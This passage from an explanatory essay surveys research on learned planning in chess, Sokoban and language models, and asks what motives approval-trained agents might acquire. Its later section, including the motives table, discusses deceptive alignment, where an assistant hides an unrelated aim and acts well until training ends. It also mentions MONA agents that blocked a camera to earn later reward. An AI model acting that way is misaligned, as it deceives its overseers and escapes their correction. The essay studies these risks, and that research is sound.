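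A player that wanted checkmate and could see it three moves away would take it. The network instead scores the winning moves equally, as expected if it chooses by the predicted rating. This is only one kind of situation, and a player with poor foresight might also dither. But it is direct evidence that a strong player can choose well-aimed moves without the final result determining its choice.

Ruoss and colleagues didn't examine how the network predicts the ratings. Among smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters, one with eight layers solved 79.5% of puzzles, compared with 54.7% for one with two layers, and using more than sixteen layers brought no improvement. The gain from added layers is consistent with a calculation done in stages, such as looking ahead, but more layers can also help a network recognize complicated patterns.

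### Looking for future moves inside a network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the computation in a similar network. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a network with a search program. The researchers studied the network alone, which takes a position as input and assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass. Its developers had trained it on the results of searches by an earlier version, so it had learned to produce in one pass the answers that the earlier version reached by looking ahead.

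The team collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. Each solution includes a move by the player, the opponent's reply, and the player's next move. The team wanted to know whether the network works out that later move before choosing the first.

To test causation, the researchers altered a copy of each puzzle slightly, for example by adding a piece, so that the network preferred a different move. They ran the network on both versions and copied its internal values for a single square from the altered run into the original run. If the output changed, the network must have been using information stored on that square. Replacing the values for the square where the later move lands had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, the average change was enough to cut the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Leaving out that square, the altered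 square and the first move's destination, the most important remaining square had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

They also found a component that often passes information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. In over a tenth of the puzzles, blocking this connection, one number among about 1.5 million of its kind, cut the probability of the correct move by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. They trained a simple classifier to read the later move from the network's internal values, and it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for one trained on an untrained copy of the network. This shows that the network contains information about the later move, and the interventions show that it uses that information.

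Jenner and colleagues chose difficult positions, so their results don't show how often the network looks ahead. They also studied only one line of play, but a search, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, has to consider alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible sequences of moves, though this varies greatly between positions.

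Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer version of Leela in more detail in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They approximated the network's components with large sets of simpler features, many of which have a recognizable meaning, such as the squares a bishop can reach. They then suppressed individual features and measured the effect on each candidate move. In one position, White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The team traced this preference to the network giving too much weight to a defensive task involving a pawn.

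Lin and colleagues found that the network's calculations for different candidate moves run largely in parallel. This is closer to a search than following one line would be, because the network evaluates alternatives. But alternatives can be evaluated without comparing where they lead, as when a shopkeeper judges several suppliers by their reputations. A search for outcomes has to make that comparison, and these results show parts of such a search but not the whole algorithm.

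### Changing a plan and watching the behaviour

The chess networks learned from the output of search programs, so they might have copied planning already in their data. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned from rewards alone. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can make a level unsolvable with one wrong push. It is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no separate model for predicting what its actions do. It has a memory, however, and performs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

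Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the agent's memory to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Together, these predictions form a map of what the agent is going to do. The maps usually showed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends at once, and sometimes the agent dropped an obvious route that wouldn't work and built a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the maps became more accurate, so the agent was using the extra time to improve its plans.

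To test whether the maps guide behaviour, the team built levels with a short solution, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They altered the agent's memory so that the map showed the long route, then checked whether the agent solved the level that way. They did this separately in each of the network's three layers and made random changes of similar size for comparison.

| Planned route that the researchers changed | Success in the three layers | Success with random changes |
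|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6%, 90.1%, 98.8% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56.2%, 72.7%, 80.6% | 4–32% |

The maps also became readable around the point in training when the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. Together, these results are strong evidence that rewards can produce an internal planner that nobody built in. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence for another network design and another game, but leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

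Anthropic found a simpler kind of planning in a language model in 2025. Its researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". They found that internal features for possible final words, including "rabbit" and "habit", were active before the model began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to that word. The model had therefore chosen the last word before writing the rest of the line, although it produces text one word at a time.

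An approval-directed agent could also plan ahead within a single action. An AI assistant writing a sales email for a shop may choose the closing offer before it writes the greeting. The shop's owner rates the whole email, so this plan covers only the action she approves and doesn't show whether the assistant also plans for next month.

### When a network finds a move and plays another

Finding a plan inside a network doesn't establish that the plan controls what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) took the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied and applied its output stage to each earlier layer. This shows which move the network would have chosen if its computation had stopped at that layer. In many puzzles, it would have chosen the correct move at a middle layer, but its final choice was wrong.

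Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the look-ahead tests on them. The network still represented the later moves of the correct solution, and those representations still affected its output. But the last layers increasingly favoured safe play. The correct move was usually a forcing move, such as a check or a capture, and the network replaced it with a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. When the researchers pushed the network's internal values away from this bias towards safety, it played the correct move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

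The network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. Two parts of a consequentialist optimizer, the forecast and the ranking of results, were therefore present, but they didn't determine the network's choice in these positions.

The training signal didn't favor this, since the searches that the network learned from would have put almost all their weight on the solution. Training produced both the look-ahead and the habit of caution, and the habit sometimes overrode the look-ahead. An approval-directed agent might also combine search with habits. Its habits could block a dangerous plan that its search had found, but they could equally override a careful prediction that the overseer would object.

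### Whether capable agents must contain a world model

The premise that an agent must model consequences to predict ratings well also has a mathematical counterpart. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that act to achieve a given goal. The goal can have several stages, such as reaching one state and then another, and can offer alternatives. The environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, the agent fully observes the current state, and every state is reachable from every other.

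Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and $\hat P$ the estimate that one can extract from the agent's choices. Suppose that for every goal with up to $n$ stages, the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. Then, for $n$ greater than 1,

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as a perfect one on goals with up to 101 stages, the error is at most 0.1. With 10,001 stages, it is at most 0.01. An agent that can pursue long goals must therefore encode accurate information about its world, even if it often fails.

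In the proof, an observer extracts this information by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, a shop assistant might have to bet on whether a discount offer will bring in more than 30 orders from 100 customers. By varying the 30 and seeing where the assistant switches its bet, the observer can estimate how likely one customer is to order, without the assistant having to state the probability.

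Richens and colleagues prove that completely short-sighted agents don't need a world model. If an agent only ever has to reach a goal immediately after its first action, it can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

The theorem about long goals depends on what an agent can achieve, not on how developers trained it, so it can apply to an approval-directed agent, even though such an agent seems short-sighted because it considers only the rating of its present action. Suppose the owner can set the assistant any errand with many stages, and she rates each step by how much it helps. If the assistant completes every such errand nearly as often as the best possible agent would, and its world fits the theorem's other assumptions, it must encode a world model, even though it learned with a discount factor of 0. An assistant that learned only to rate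 routine emails doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

The theorem also doesn't determine where the model is. If the assistant consults its owner before every step, the capable agent is the assistant and owner together, and the owner may hold all the knowledge. If the assistant works overnight, guided by predicted ratings, it has to hold the knowledge itself. Christiano wanted one Hugh to oversee many Arthurs, even when Hugh wasn't working, so the theorem probably applies to an Arthur with broad enough abilities.

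The theorem assumes that the agent can see everything, which isn't true in real shops, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond fully observed worlds. A more important limit for the objection, which Richens and colleagues state themselves, is that they prove an agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem therefore supports the premise about modelling consequences, but the premise about searching for them depends on the experiments.

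### What a plan is for

The experiments establish that training can produce networks that plan. A case against approval-directed agents also requires knowing what the plans are for. The Sokoban agent earned its rewards over whole levels, so it isn't surprising that it planned how to finish them. The chess networks learned to match a search program's judgements, which almost always agree with what wins. Their look-ahead could be aimed at predicting those judgements or at winning, and in most positions nobody could tell which.

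In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organization Redwood Research start from the idea that training strengthens a motive to the extent that the motive causes behaviour that training reinforces. Very different motives can cause such behaviour. An AI system may want reward or something closely tied to it. It may have an unrelated long-term aim and behave well because this preserves its influence. Or it may have a mix of narrower drives that together happen to produce highly rewarded behaviour.

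Applied to a shop assistant whose training reinforces each action only by the owner's immediate rating, their approach gives different results for different motives:

| What the assistant wants | When training would count against it |
|---|---|
| A high rating for its present action | Never, if it predicts ratings well |
| High ratings over the coming months | When it accepts a low rating now to earn better ones later |
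| Higher sales | When it takes an action that sells well but that the owner dislikes |
| Something unrelated, for which it needs to remain in use | When it acts on that aim during training |
| Many separate things, through habits such as politeness and caution | When a habit leads to a poorly rated action |

An assistant that wants something unrelated to its ratings, and that understands its training, can avoid all penalties by doing what the owner rates highly until training ends. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. Training on immediate approval doesn't favor such an assistant over one that simply wants a high rating, but it doesn't eliminate it either. Ordinary training can reward an agent for giving up something now to gain more later, as it did when agents in the MONA experiments blocked the camera, so it gives long-term aims more opportunities to develop.

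Several motives can earn equally high ratings, so the result also depends on which of them training finds first or represents most simply, and this is hard to predict. Wanting sales might be simpler than modelling a particular owner's opinions, which would favour the assistant with a goal in the world. But an assistant that starts as a language model already understands people's opinions in detail, so predicting approval may be easy for it. The forgotten chess puzzles suggest that a patchwork is also realistic, at least for a network of that size.

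Developers can influence the result by including conflicts in training. If the owner often gives low ratings to actions that would raise sales, an assistant that wants sales will make visible mistakes that training will correct. But such conflicts help less against an assistant that hides an unrelated aim, because it recognizes what the owner wants and does it.

The methods of Bush and colleagues suggest a more direct test. Researchers could train an agent on approval alone, locate its internal forecasts of sales and of the owner's rating, and then raise the sales forecast while holding the predicted rating fixed. If the agent changed its action, it would be pursuing sales. If only changes to the predicted rating affected its choice, its planning would serve approval, however detailed its forecasts were. None of the planning studies described here ran this test.
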